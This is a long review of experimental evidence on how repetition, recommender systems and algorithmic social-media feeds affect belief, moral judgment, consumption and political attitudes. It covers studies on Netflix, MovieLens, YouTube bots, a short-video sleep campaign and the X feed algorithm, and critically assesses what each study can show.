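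When people first saw a claim, the effect of repetition was 0.47 if they just read it, but 0.10 if they judged its truth. If they learned that a claim was false, they rated it on average as less true than claims they had never seen (−0.18). Feedback and information about unreliable sources accounted for most of this reversal. Simple "false" labels had no reliable effect, but this result rests on only five estimates. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

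The effect seems to last. It averaged 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week. These figures come from different studies with different materials, so dividing 0.25 by 0.46 does not give a retention rate. Many studies have no long follow-up. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, a registered replication from 2026, had none, so it can't show whether belief in a repeated conspiracy theory persists.

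Believing what one has heard often is generally reasonable because, as Zajdler and Schnuerch point out, people usually meet a true statement more often than any one of its false alternatives. It becomes less reliable when something other than truth determines how often a claim appears, as in a feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement. Ye and colleagues found that repetition increased belief at least as much for reworded claims as for identical ones, although they had only 16 estimates for reworded claims. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* reviews research finding that repetition can also make a view seem more widely shared than it is, including when different sources word the same point differently.

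An average of 0.37 could hide a minority who are much more suggestible than everyone else. Researchers have looked for personality traits that predict this and found contradictory results. Zajdler and Schnuerch blame noisy measurement. The reliability of one person's score is

ρ = γ²/(γ² + 2/L)

where L is the number of statements in each condition and γ is the spread of true effects between people divided by the noise in a single judgment. Suppose γ is 0.2. With 20 old and 20 new statements, reliability is 0.29, so most of the visible difference between two people is noise. Reaching 0.75 would take 150 of each. Until more experiments measure individuals well, nobody can say with much confidence who is most at risk from a repetitive feed.

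### Repeated wrongdoing

Repetition can also soften moral judgment. *The Moral Repetition Effect* reports seven experiments in which 3,301 people judged wrongdoings as less unethical and less deserving of punishment if they had already read descriptions of them. The proposed explanation is that each reading dulls the reader's anger, and less angry people judge less harshly. The opposite result was plausible because, under the salience theory of mere exposure, repetition should strengthen feelings about bad things, and it might also make a scandal seem more notorious.

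Seeing a stereotype once before may be enough to change how people judge it. Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *True and Moral by Repetition*, showed Americans flattering stereotypes such as "Italians are family-oriented" for two seconds each. Participants later rated the repeated stereotypes as truer than new ones, with within-person effects of 0.37 and 0.30 in two experiments. In the second experiment, a separate group rated how wrong it would be to apply each stereotype to someone new. They judged the repeated stereotypes slightly less wrong, at 42.1 out of 100 compared with 44.2 for new ones, a within-person effect of 0.27. Each participant completed the study in one session of about six minutes.

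For social media, the more relevant judgment is whether it is wrong to share a falsehood. Effron and Raj found in 2020 that people thought it less unethical to publish and share a fake headline they had seen before, even when the researchers had clearly labelled it as false and the participants didn't believe it. Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025), in *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*, report a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea with a somewhat different procedure. Their study is a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers had results, so it should count for more than another unregistered study. Both studies measured how people judge spreading a falsehood, and someone can grow more relaxed about a false story without believing it or liking it any better.

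In the most realistic test of moral repetition, *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron sent headlines to participants' phones during their daily lives. Participants received five headlines a day for 15 days, one every two hours. Some were invented reports of corporate misconduct, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, and the researchers varied how often each person received each one. On day 16, 607 people rated eight of these headlines and eight new ones. Counting that final survey, they had seen each repeated headline 2, 4, 8 or 16 times.

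Participants rated the repeated wrongdoings at 79.40 out of 100 for unethicality and the new ones at 80.85. The difference was about 1.5 points (a within-person effect of 0.12), compared with an average of 2.3 points in the laboratory. Ratings were generally more lenient after more repetitions. Participants condemned the repeated wrongdoings slightly less even though they found those stories truer.

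Some participants may have guessed the purpose, since the researchers told them before the ratings that they might recognize some headlines. But the experiment was preregistered, and every participant rated both repeated and new headlines, so the high dropout rate can't explain the difference in ratings. The experiment is good evidence that the effect survives distraction and gaps of hours or days between messages, and also evidence that the effect is small.

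### Two weeks of health news

Secară and Opre (2026), in *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News*, tested exposure closer to that of a slanted feed. They randomly assigned Romanian adults, mostly students, to read positive, negative or mixed articles about dietary supplements, or neutral articles about space. Participants read a different article of 450 to 500 words each day. At the start, after a week and after two weeks, they rated how effective and how harmful supplements are and whether they would recommend them to a loved one. They also took an Implicit Association Test, the sorting task in which mere exposure to nonsense words had produced a small effect.

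The negative articles lowered the combined ratings by 53 points on the researchers' index (published d = 1.02), and the positive ones raised them by 15 points (d = 0.30). These are within-person effects, which tend to look large. The negative group ended 33 points lower than the people who had read about space (d = 0.32). This is a better estimate of the articles' effect because it accounts for any effect of two weeks of repeated questioning.

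The articles seem to have changed what people were willing to say about supplements, but their quick associations, measured by the Implicit Association Test, did not reliably change (p = 0.08). Neither the time people spent reading nor their initial attitudes explained whose views changed.

The experiment has other limitations. Of the 345 people who enrolled, 117 dropped out, and the platform removed anyone who missed a day. The positive group finished with 68 people and the negative group with 51, so the articles may have affected who stayed. The mixed group also became more negative (d = 0.50), but because of a technical error, its members always read a negative article the day before each assessment. Nobody read the same article repeatedly, and no group read just one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of accumulating arguments. A reader who learns over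 two weeks about side effects, drug interactions and weak regulation has good reason to think worse of supplements.

### Biased search results, posts and spoken answers

*The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, by Epstein, Newland and Tang, reports by far the largest effects. Its three experiments used imitations of Google, Twitter and Amazon's Alexa, with 1,488 eligible US voters screened as undecided. In each experiment, participants read short biographies of two candidates, stated their vote, used the platform, and stated their vote again. Most did this for three rounds, with content favouring the same candidate each time. Control groups saw balanced content and barely changed.

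In the search experiment, the candidates were Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, and participants had up to 15 minutes per search. Everyone in a given round could reach pages favouring either candidate, but the ranking put pages favouring one candidate first. Each later search mixed new results with some from earlier rounds.

The other two experiments used Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, rivals to lead Australia in 2019, whom the participants hardly knew. In the Twitter version, each round had 14 posts, two of which were news alerts damaging to one candidate. In the Alexa version, participants picked two questions per round and heard answers that favoured one candidate.

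The main measure is an index that the researchers call vote manipulation power:

index = (p′ − p)/p × 100

where p is the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate before the exposure and p′ is the number afterwards. If 50 people out of 100 support a candidate at first and 60 do afterwards, the index is 20%, but the candidate's share of the vote has risen by 10 percentage points. The same 10-point rise gives an index of 100% if the candidate starts with 10 supporters and 12.5% if the candidate starts with 80.

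| Platform | Index after one, two and three rounds | Shift on the vote scale (−5 to 5) | Change in liking after three rounds: favoured candidate, opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 14.3%, 20.2%, 22.6% | 0.40, 0.58, 0.60 | +0.11, −0.83 |
| Posts | 49.7%, 61.8%, 69.1% | 1.83, 2.31, 2.64 | +0.05, −3.67 |
| Voice assistant | 72.1%, 91.2%, 98.6% | 2.08, 2.81, 3.18 | +1.14, −2.55 |

The content favoured a randomly chosen candidate, who should therefore have started with about half the votes. If so, the final index values correspond to shifts of roughly 11, 35 and 49 percentage points. Dividing the final shifts on the vote scale by the initial spread of answers gives about 0.2, 1.0 and 1.2 SD. The effects in the two Australian experiments are very large on both measures.

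The three experiments provide less evidence about repetition, because in each one about two thirds of the final shift on the vote scale had appeared after the first round. Each further round added less than the one before, although Epstein and colleagues describe the effects as additive. In the search experiment, the third round added 0.02 points.

That experiment also included people who searched only once, which gives the cleanest comparison between one exposure and three. On the index, the effect of three searches was about twice that of one (22.6% against 11.5%). On the vote scale, the shift was no larger after three searches (0.60) than after one (0.62). The measures can disagree because the index counts only people who switch sides. Undecided voters are close to switching, so a small change in preference can change their vote while hardly moving the average on the scale.

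The liking scores show that votes shifted in the Twitter version because participants came to like the opponent much less, while their liking for the favoured candidate hardly changed. Familiarity can't explain the drop, since mere exposure should have made people like a frequently mentioned name more. The alerts were also different every time. Each round, a participant who knew almost nothing about either man learned two bad things about one and none about the other. Changing one's vote is a sensible response to such one-sided information.

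Real voters usually have more to go on than these participants did. The researchers chose undecided people, and for the Australian contest they also excluded anyone who knew the candidates or much about Australian politics. No friends, rival campaigns or party loyalties countered what participants saw. Effects were far smaller for Trump and Clinton, whom participants rated at about 8 out of 10 for familiarity, though the platform and the content also differed. Participants answered immediately after each round, so the experiments don't show how long the effects last, as Epstein and colleagues acknowledge.

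The researchers did not preregister their methods, and they published the search data nine years after collecting them. They also randomly discarded about a third of the usable participants from the search experiment to make the groups equal in size, which their statistical tests did not require. These problems do not make the large Australian effects likely to be flukes, but they matter more for the modest search results, where different measures lead to different conclusions.

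Epstein and colleagues reply that experiments like theirs may understate the danger, because real users might meet similarly biased content dozens or hundreds of times before an election, and rivals may be unable to counter what a platform's algorithm shows. Three rounds in one sitting is indeed a poor model of a campaign. But their argument holds only if later exposures keep adding to the effect, and in their own experiments the gains shrank quickly. A longer campaign also gives people time to forget and to hear from the other side. Experiments on live feeds, where exposure lasts for weeks, are a better test of whether the effects build up.

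### Belief, moral judgment, liking and votes

| What people met repeatedly | What moved | Size | When researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts | Purchases | 0.03% more sales in the long term per 1% more advertising | Varies |
| Factual claims | Belief | 0.37 on average, 0.17 for headlines | Minutes to weeks later |
| The same reports of wrongdoing | Moral judgment, and belief | 0.12 within-person for moral judgment | The day after the texts ended |
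| Different articles against supplements | Stated beliefs and willingness to recommend | 0.32 against the control group | The day after the last article |
| Content favouring one candidate | Stated vote, and liking for the opponent | Index of 22.6% to 98.6% | Immediately |

The supplement and election experiments changed the information people had, so their results can't show whether preferences changed. The texting experiment comes closer to holding information fixed, because participants could see each headline as they rated it, and the headlines differed in how often participants had seen them before. A moral rating of a single act isn't quite a preference, but it is an evaluation, and encountering the same wrongdoing up to 16 times changed that rating by about 1.5 points out of 100.

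## Field experiments on recommendations and what people consume

Companies that run recommender systems can test changes on millions of customers for weeks or months, which no laboratory can do. But they mostly record consumption, such as hours watched and titles started. If people watch more of something after the software recommends it, they may have grown familiar with it, come to like it by choosing it, discovered that it suits them, or found it more easily. Whether an experiment can distinguish these explanations depends on what its designers held fixed.

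### How much viewing recommendations cause

About 80% of viewing hours on Netflix come from its recommendations, according to Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. Without personalized recommendations, viewing would apparently fall by much less than 80%, because most people would still find something to watch. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) modelled the choices of two million American subscribers. They estimate that engagement would fall by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random and by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone.

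The same model compares a person who is recommended a title because the software predicts they will watch it with an average subscriber who isn't recommended it. The first person is much more likely to watch. The model attributes 51.3% of the difference to selection, because this person was more likely to watch the title anyway, and 41.9% to targeting, because a recommendation has more effect on the people the software picks. The remaining 6.8% is the effect of showing the title to anyone at all, which Zielnicki and colleagues call exposure. These shares assume that recommendations are as good as random once the model accounts for the software's data on each user. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of a separate randomized experiment.

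Netflix has also tested its recommender directly. From February to April 2025, it froze the software for some subscribers and kept improving it for others, with 8.5 million people in the experiment. Over the 60 days, people with the improved version watched 0.37% more hours and 1.2% more different titles. They also gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings, but the share of their plays that earned a thumbs-up fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the extra plays included titles people only marginally wanted to watch. So the better recommender got people to watch more, with no sign that they liked each title more. Easier access to suitable titles could account for the whole effect, and the experiment can't exclude any of the other explanations either. (The researchers on both papers worked for Netflix.)

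### Recommending films at random

MovieLens is a non-commercial website where people rate films they have seen and get suggestions for others. It doesn't stream films, so users watch them elsewhere and come back to rate them. For each user in their experiment, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into groups of three with nearly equal predictions. Within each group, they randomly assigned one film to each of three sets:

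- The site neither recommended control films nor asked about them.
- "Exposure-only" films could appear in a survey.
- Recommended films could appear in the survey and also among the eight "top picks" on the home page.

The researchers randomized films rather than people, so each user's recommended films started out about as appealing to that user as the control films. This avoids the usual problem of a recommender picking things people would have liked anyway.

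In the MovieLens experiment, "exposure" meant only being asked about a film in a survey, which came up on days when a user visited the site. The survey showed the titles and posters of ten films and asked whether the user had seen each one. If not, the user said what rating they expected to give it and how sure they were. A user might see a film in the survey once or twice, whereas Zajonc's participants saw some items 25 times before rating them. The exposure-only films therefore test whether drawing attention to a film makes people watch it, and provide very little evidence about the mere exposure effect.

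The experiment ran from March to October 2021, and the main analysis covers 1,006 users. It was preregistered, but the registry entry, *The Value of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, 2021), is dated 14 May, more than six weeks after the first users joined and over five months before data collection ended.

The table covers the films that the site recommended or asked about, and the other films in their groups of three. The stricter measure counts a film only if the user had previously marked it as unseen or gave a viewing date during the experiment. The looser one counts any new rating.

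| Set | Watched, stricter measure | Watched, looser measure |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Exposure-only | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Recommended | 3.2% | 3.6% |

On the stricter measure, recommending a film raised the chance that someone watched it by 2 percentage points (about 0.18 SD), nearly tripling a very low starting rate. Asking about a film added only 0.2 points. Asking appears to matter more on the looser measure, but the survey may have prompted people to rate films they had seen years earlier.

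Aridor and colleagues argue that recommendations work mainly by informing people. A top pick comes with a predicted rating, and users can click through to the trailer, cast and synopsis. Recommending a film raised the share of users who opened its details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a base of 1.2%. Asking users about a film had no effect on that share. Users were also more likely to watch films they expected to rate highly and felt sure about.

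The direct evidence that recommendations changed beliefs is much weaker. On average, a recommendation neither made people surer of their expected rating nor moved that rating closer to the site's prediction. Both effects appeared only among people who had started out very unsure, and they were small. For the least certain users, the estimates imply that a recommendation moved the expected rating about 0.06 points closer to the prediction on a five-point scale and lowered uncertainty by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Given how strongly beliefs predicted viewing, changes of that size would raise the chance of watching a film by roughly 0.1 percentage points, less than a tenth of the increase the recommendations produced.

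Aridor and colleagues reply that their test is conservative. They could measure beliefs only about films that people hadn't yet watched, so anyone whom a recommendation convinced to watch a film dropped out of the comparison. That is fair, but it means the test left most of the proposed mechanism unmeasured. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, still concludes that informing users about a film matters more than drawing their attention to it, particularly for less experienced users.

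The experiment rules out one of the four explanations, that having chosen a film in the past made users like it more, because users hadn't seen these films before. It also suggests that seeing a poster once or twice has little effect. It can't fully rule out familiarity, because a top pick could stay on the home page for several visits. Nor can it separate information from convenience, because recommended films were also easier to look up. People learned about the films from a predicted rating or a trailer, so any effect of that information would be a change in their beliefs about a film rather than in their taste. The main results measure how many films people watched and don't show whether they enjoyed a film more because the site had recommended it.

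Watching a film may have longer-lasting effects than seeing a recommendation for it. Users felt surer about unseen films that resembled ones they had already watched, but earlier recommendations of similar films made no detectable difference. This is only a correlation, but it suggests how one successful recommendation could lead someone to watch more films in the same genre. They would know better what to expect, even if their underlying taste stayed the same.

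### A campaign against late-night viewing

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to persuade users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for about a week. The boost stopped for each user once they received a clip. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed 200,000 users, half of them from the boosted group.

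The campaign backfired, and during the week it ran, the boosted group used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall. Only 18.5% of the boosted group received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the control group, so the effect on those who received one because of the boost must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that these people's night use rose by 93%.

The effect also outlasted the campaign. In the weekly figures, extra night use fell from 13.8% in the campaign week to 3.6% eight weeks later, or 26% of its campaign-week level. Extra total use settled at about 0.8% to 1.0% for six weeks and then became too small to detect.

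A reminder to sleep seems unlikely to have given anyone a new taste for staying up. Luo and colleagues propose that the software changed instead:

1. Before the campaign, it underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it collected little evidence that could correct the mistake.
2. The boost put a celebrity clip in front of these users, and they responded to it.
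3. The software updated its estimates from those responses and went on recommending different videos after the boost ended.

Luo and colleagues call this a preference-discovery mechanism, but here the software does the discovering. The users may have liked these videos all along.

The contents of the feeds support part of this account. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up a 3.9% larger share of the boosted group's recommendations than of the control group's, and books took up a 2.4% smaller share. Categories gained more if, before the campaign, they had often appeared in the feeds of people who liked celebrity videos. Use of live streams didn't change, as one would expect if the video feed was responsible, because a separate system recommends live streams.

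Luo and colleagues also tested whether the clips had increased users' interest in celebrity culture, which should have made them more willing to watch the celebrity-related videos they were offered. Users became more willing to watch recommended videos of almost every kind, with no clearly larger increase for celebrity-related categories. Luo and colleagues think the software had become better at picking individual videos within each category, but they say they can't fully rule out that users had just become keener on the app, which would produce the same pattern.

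Other details fit less well with the idea that the software had detected an unmet demand for celebrity videos. If it had, their share of recommendations should have grown the most, but it grew by only 0.6% after the campaign, from 2.03% to about 2.04%, while the share of games grew from 3.92% to about 4.07%. Perhaps the software mostly detected that these users were awake at 3 a.m. and began recommending what other people who stay up late watch. Luo and colleagues also predicted that the celebrity share would grow most among users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

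The experiment almost rules out familiarity with the clips as the cause, because the boost showed each person at most one clip. Other explanations remain possible. The changed feeds offered users different videos, and over eight weeks they could have discovered new interests, come to like what they kept choosing, or formed a habit of late-night viewing. The platform removed the boost but kept the recommender running with everything it had learned from the campaign. A lasting change in behaviour therefore can't show that anyone's preferences changed, even if Luo and colleagues are wrong about celebrity videos.

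### Bots that stop choosing

Researchers studying YouTube have mostly asked whether its recommendations lead people towards extreme political videos. They can't tell from viewing records, because what someone watches depends on both their own choices and what the site offers. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* by using programs that log in to YouTube and watch videos.

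The researchers took viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing had been logged between October 2021 and December 2022. They selected 125 people, including many heavy viewers of far-right videos, who are rare in the full panel. For each person, they ran four bots. All four first watched 60 videos from the person's history in the original order, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos from that history, while the other three stopped copying the person. Of those three, one always played the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the home page.

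The first bot's viewing reflects both the recommendations and the person's choices, while the other bots' viewing reflects the recommendations alone. The bots that only followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if YouTube were pulling people towards the extremes. The gap was small for people who mostly watched centrist videos and large for people who watched a lot of far-right ones. It stayed about the same over the 60 videos, so following the recommendations for longer did not lead the bots steadily towards more extreme videos.

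A second experiment tested how long YouTube keeps recommending videos based on an old interest. Bots built up a far-right viewing history of 30 or 120 videos and then switched to moderate news. With either history, far-right recommendations essentially disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos of the switch. They lasted longer on the home page, especially after the 120-video history. Someone who loses interest in a subject can therefore change their sidebar fairly quickly, which limits how much the sidebar could reinforce the old taste.

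Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, people's viewing mostly reflects their own preferences. The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommendations, on their own, push partisan viewers toward more extreme content. But "preference" here covers everything that made a person's viewing differ from the bot's, including links from friends and other websites, subscriptions, searches and habits.

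The gap also can't show where a preference came from. If years of recommendations had made someone enjoy far-right videos, that taste would show up in their history and count as their own. Recommendations can also matter even when they are moderate on average. Suppose a sidebar lists 29 moderate videos and one extreme one that the viewer would never have found alone. A bot picking at random will usually choose a moderate video, but the viewer may choose the extreme one. The comparison attributes that difference entirely to the viewer.

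So the bots exclude only one version of the fourth explanation, in which people watch partisan videos because those are what YouTube mostly puts in front of them. Familiarity, choosing and discovery could all have shaped the viewers' tastes before the experiment began. (Whether feeds change political attitudes is a separate question, which researchers have tested by surveying people rather than by running bots.)

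### Looking for a change of taste

Music services come closest to the laboratory setting, because people play the same song many times. *Ex2Vec* analyses streaming data in which the probability of listening to new albums rose with repeated exposure and then fell, while for classic rock it fell from the start. This looks like the rise and fall seen in laboratory experiments, with classic rock listeners apparently past the peak already because they had heard the songs elsewhere for years.

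The rise could also come from listeners dropping out, as in the supermarket data. When people who don't care for a new album stop playing it, the average rises even if nobody's liking changes. New albums also get publicity, which could raise listening for a few weeks and then fade. The curve is what one would expect if repetition changed liking, but the logs can't rule out any of the four explanations.

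Experiments on displayed ratings have more control. In a preregistered online experiment, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (*Beyond the Stars*, 2026) found that showing ratings raised participants' earnings when everyone ranked the products the same way. When different types of consumer valued different products, average earnings stayed the same, but earnings shifted towards whichever type the early ratings happened to favour. The ratings changed choices by leading people to believe, correctly or incorrectly, that a product suited them. The experiment did not measure whether the ratings also changed people's tastes.

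A similar problem affects any experiment in which a high displayed rating makes people willing to pay more for a song they haven't heard. The rating is evidence that the song is good, so paying more is reasonable. It would be stronger evidence of a changed preference if the rating still raised the price people would pay after they had listened to the whole song. Aridor and colleagues make the same distinction between their MovieLens results, which concern films people hadn't seen, and a 2003 study of how displayed predictions affect people's opinions of films they had seen. Even for a film someone has seen, a higher rating given with the prediction on screen may only be a polite adjustment towards it. To rule that out, the researcher would have to hide the prediction and ask again later.

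*Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) measured preferences, but only before the recommendations. Participants first made choices that revealed how much they disliked risk, then picked from lists of lotteries paying $0, $5 or $10. One algorithm selected and ordered the lotteries purely by their value to the participant, while a second also favoured lotteries that would cost a platform less. With the second algorithm, people chose lotteries with lower average payouts. On average, they were willing to pay for the first algorithm, but the amount had little relation to how much they would gain from it.

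This shows that a biased recommender can lead people to worse outcomes even if their preferences stay the same. But the two algorithms offered different lists, so the participants' options were not held constant, and there was no second test of their attitude to risk. The experiment therefore demonstrates the fourth explanation but does not rule out the other three.

No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to different recommendations on a real service, removed the recommender, and then measured what they preferred. The Spotify experiment by Manolovitz and Ogihara lacked comparable ratings for songs that weren't repeated. The sleep campaign had a randomized comparison and a long follow-up, but no measure of liking and no period without the recommender.

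Netflix could run such a trial by adding to the long experiments it already runs, in which some subscribers keep an old version of its recommender. At the end of one, it could show both groups the same unpersonalized list for a week, like the plain page in the imagined music experiment. The two versions would probably need to differ by more than 60 days of routine improvements, which changed viewing hours by only 0.37%.

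To show that exposure changed preferences, an experiment would also have to measure what people believed about the films. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for collecting people's expectations of things they haven't tried. If two groups expected the same of a film but still differed in how much they wanted to watch it, better information would be unlikely to explain the difference.

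## Field experiments on social media feeds and political attitudes

The closest field evidence on what people value, rather than what they consume, comes from experiments on political attitudes. Researchers change what people see in their social media feeds for days or months, then survey their attitudes and policy priorities.

Asking people to rank policies by priority comes closest to measuring a preference, because they have to compare options. Other questions measure attitudes, such as how warmly someone feels towards Republicans, or views on partly factual matters, such as whether the criminal investigations into Donald Trump respected the rule of law. People's answers to any of these questions can also change because their beliefs have changed.

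Several of the experiments measure affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the opposing one. The usual tool is a feeling thermometer that runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

### Turning the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics working with Meta ran a set of large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. They found that these users spent much less time on the platforms. The users saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Yet over three months the change had no detectable effect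 on polarization or other political attitudes.

A companion study from 2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, changed the content more directly, cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. They saw more from the other political side, but none of eight preregistered measures changed detectably, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Reducing reshared posts didn't change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*.

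These experiments all took something away from people who had already used the platform, in many cases for years. An algorithm could have shaped someone's opinions in 2015 and left that person with friends, groups and habits that stay in place when the ranking changes. Turning the algorithm off tests whether it is still maintaining people's attitudes. To find out whether it changed those attitudes in the first place, researchers would have to turn it on for people who weren't using it.

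### Turning it on and off on X

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between two tabs. "Following" showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In "For you", an algorithm reordered those posts, hid some of them and added posts from other accounts.

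The researchers worked independently of X and preregistered the experiment. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic or the chronological feed, and paid them $2.50 to stay on it and take a second survey. The 4,965 people who took that survey had spent an average of just over seven weeks in the study. Before the experiment, 76% of them had used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced four groups, defined by the feed people had used before and the one they were assigned.

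| Feed before, feed during | People | Share of top priorities that match Republicans' | Call the Trump investigations unacceptable | Negative about Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological, chronological | 626 | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological, algorithmic | 580 | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic, algorithmic | 1,918 | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic, chronological | 1,841 | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

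(Republican priorities include inflation, immigration and crime. Slightly fewer people answered the question about Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine.)

The difference between the first two rows is the effect of switching the algorithm on. Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index, on which the switch moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). The effects on the separate measures were similar: 0.11 SD for policy priorities, 0.08 SD for the Trump investigations and 0.12 SD for the war in Ukraine. Republicans and independents seem to account for nearly all of the effect, although the sample is too small to compare parties reliably.

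Partisanship and affective polarization did not change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues change more easily than deeper political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The index moved by 0.02 SD, with an interval of about −0.03 to 0.06 calculated from the published figures, which rules out a liberal shift close to 0.12. If the two switches had equal and opposite effects, the estimates would add up to about zero. They add up to 0.14, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.24, so the asymmetry itself is statistically significant.

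### How much weight the X result can bear

The result for switching the algorithm on comes from 1,206 people, about a quarter of the sample. They were unusual users, because people have to go out of their way to use a chronological feed. They were slightly older, more likely to be white and college-educated, and more interested in hard news than people on the default feed. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other in these respects, and the asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and switching it off remained. They can't rule out unmeasured differences, such as a stronger wish for control, which could lead people both to avoid the algorithm and to react differently when they get it.

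Compliance looks adequate. About 85% of participants said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the figure was 89% among those who installed a browser extension that recorded which feed they were on. Estimates for participants who complied are close to the main estimates. About a fifth of participants dropped out before the second survey, slightly more among those who had to change feeds (22.7% versus 20.9%). The researchers checked how much this dropout could have distorted the results and found that it didn't explain them.

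Participants also knew which tab they were using, though not what the researchers expected to find. Knowing the tab seems unlikely to have made people less favourable to Zelensky.

The results in the table look more like a one-off shift that levels off within weeks than a steady drift to the right. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm answered much like those who had been on it all along. If every month on the algorithm pushed people further right, the long-term users should have been well to the right of those who had switched. However, nobody assigned people to be long-term users, so other differences between the groups could be hiding such a gap.

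### Accounts that people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises because the algorithm changes whom people follow:

1. The algorithm shows users posts by conservative activists they don't follow.
2. Some users start following these activists.
3. If the users later turn the algorithm off, the activists' posts keep arriving, because a chronological feed shows posts from every account a person follows.

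For the first step, they used the browser extension to collect the first 100 posts each person would see in each feed. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from about 15% to 17% and of liberal posts from 32% to 33%. It changed the mix of accounts much more. The share of posts from news organizations fell from 27% to 11%, while the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. The average post in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes.

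For the second step, the researchers checked which accounts the 2,387 participants who agreed to share their usernames followed at the end of the study. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of the people who had switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who hadn't. The effect was 0.17 standard deviations for conservative accounts in general and 0.18 for conservative activists. Switching the algorithm on had no detectable effect on following liberal accounts or news outlets, and switching it off didn't change whom people followed.

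Evidence for the third step comes from the chronological feeds. Among people who had switched to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points (60%) higher than among people who had never switched. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed before the experiment. The interval is wide (2.6 to 15.5 points) because only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and most had started on the algorithmic feed.

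All three steps have some support, but new follows probably can't explain the whole change in opinion. Only about 4% of people went from following no conservative accounts to following at least one. If they alone had produced the average shift of 0.12 SD, each of them would have had to move by more than 3 SD, which is implausible. The 4% figure does leave out people who already followed a conservative account and may have added more. More likely, the algorithmic feed itself changed opinions during the seven weeks, and the new follows explain why some of the same content would remain afterwards.

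### Persistence of attitudes or of supply

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that initial exposure to the algorithm has persistent effects on users' attitudes. Dolan (2026), in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, similarly writes that algorithms can have lasting effects. Both claims are broader than the experiment supports.

The researchers measured attitudes only once after the switch, at the end of the seven weeks, when the people who had switched to the algorithm were still using it. They did not test whether any change in those people's opinions would last after the algorithm was turned off. The evidence that opinions persist therefore comes from the other half of the sample, the long-term users who turned the algorithm off and kept their opinions. But the conservative share of these users' feeds did not change detectably, though they saw more posts from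 news outlets and fewer from liberal activists. If most of the persuasive content kept coming, their opinions should have stayed the same whether or not opinions last without it.

Attitudes may stay changed after the algorithm is switched off because people still see posts from accounts they followed while it was on. To test whether the change lasts without those posts, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for some weeks, switch it off, restore each person's original list of followed accounts, and measure attitudes again later.

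There is also a reason to doubt that the footprint is permanent. Twitter, as X was then called, introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, and earlier research found that it already favoured right-wing content. Many of the people on the chronological feed in 2023 had probably used the algorithm at some point. If that had marked their opinions for good, switching it on again should have had little effect. (The algorithm may have changed too much since then for this to count heavily.)

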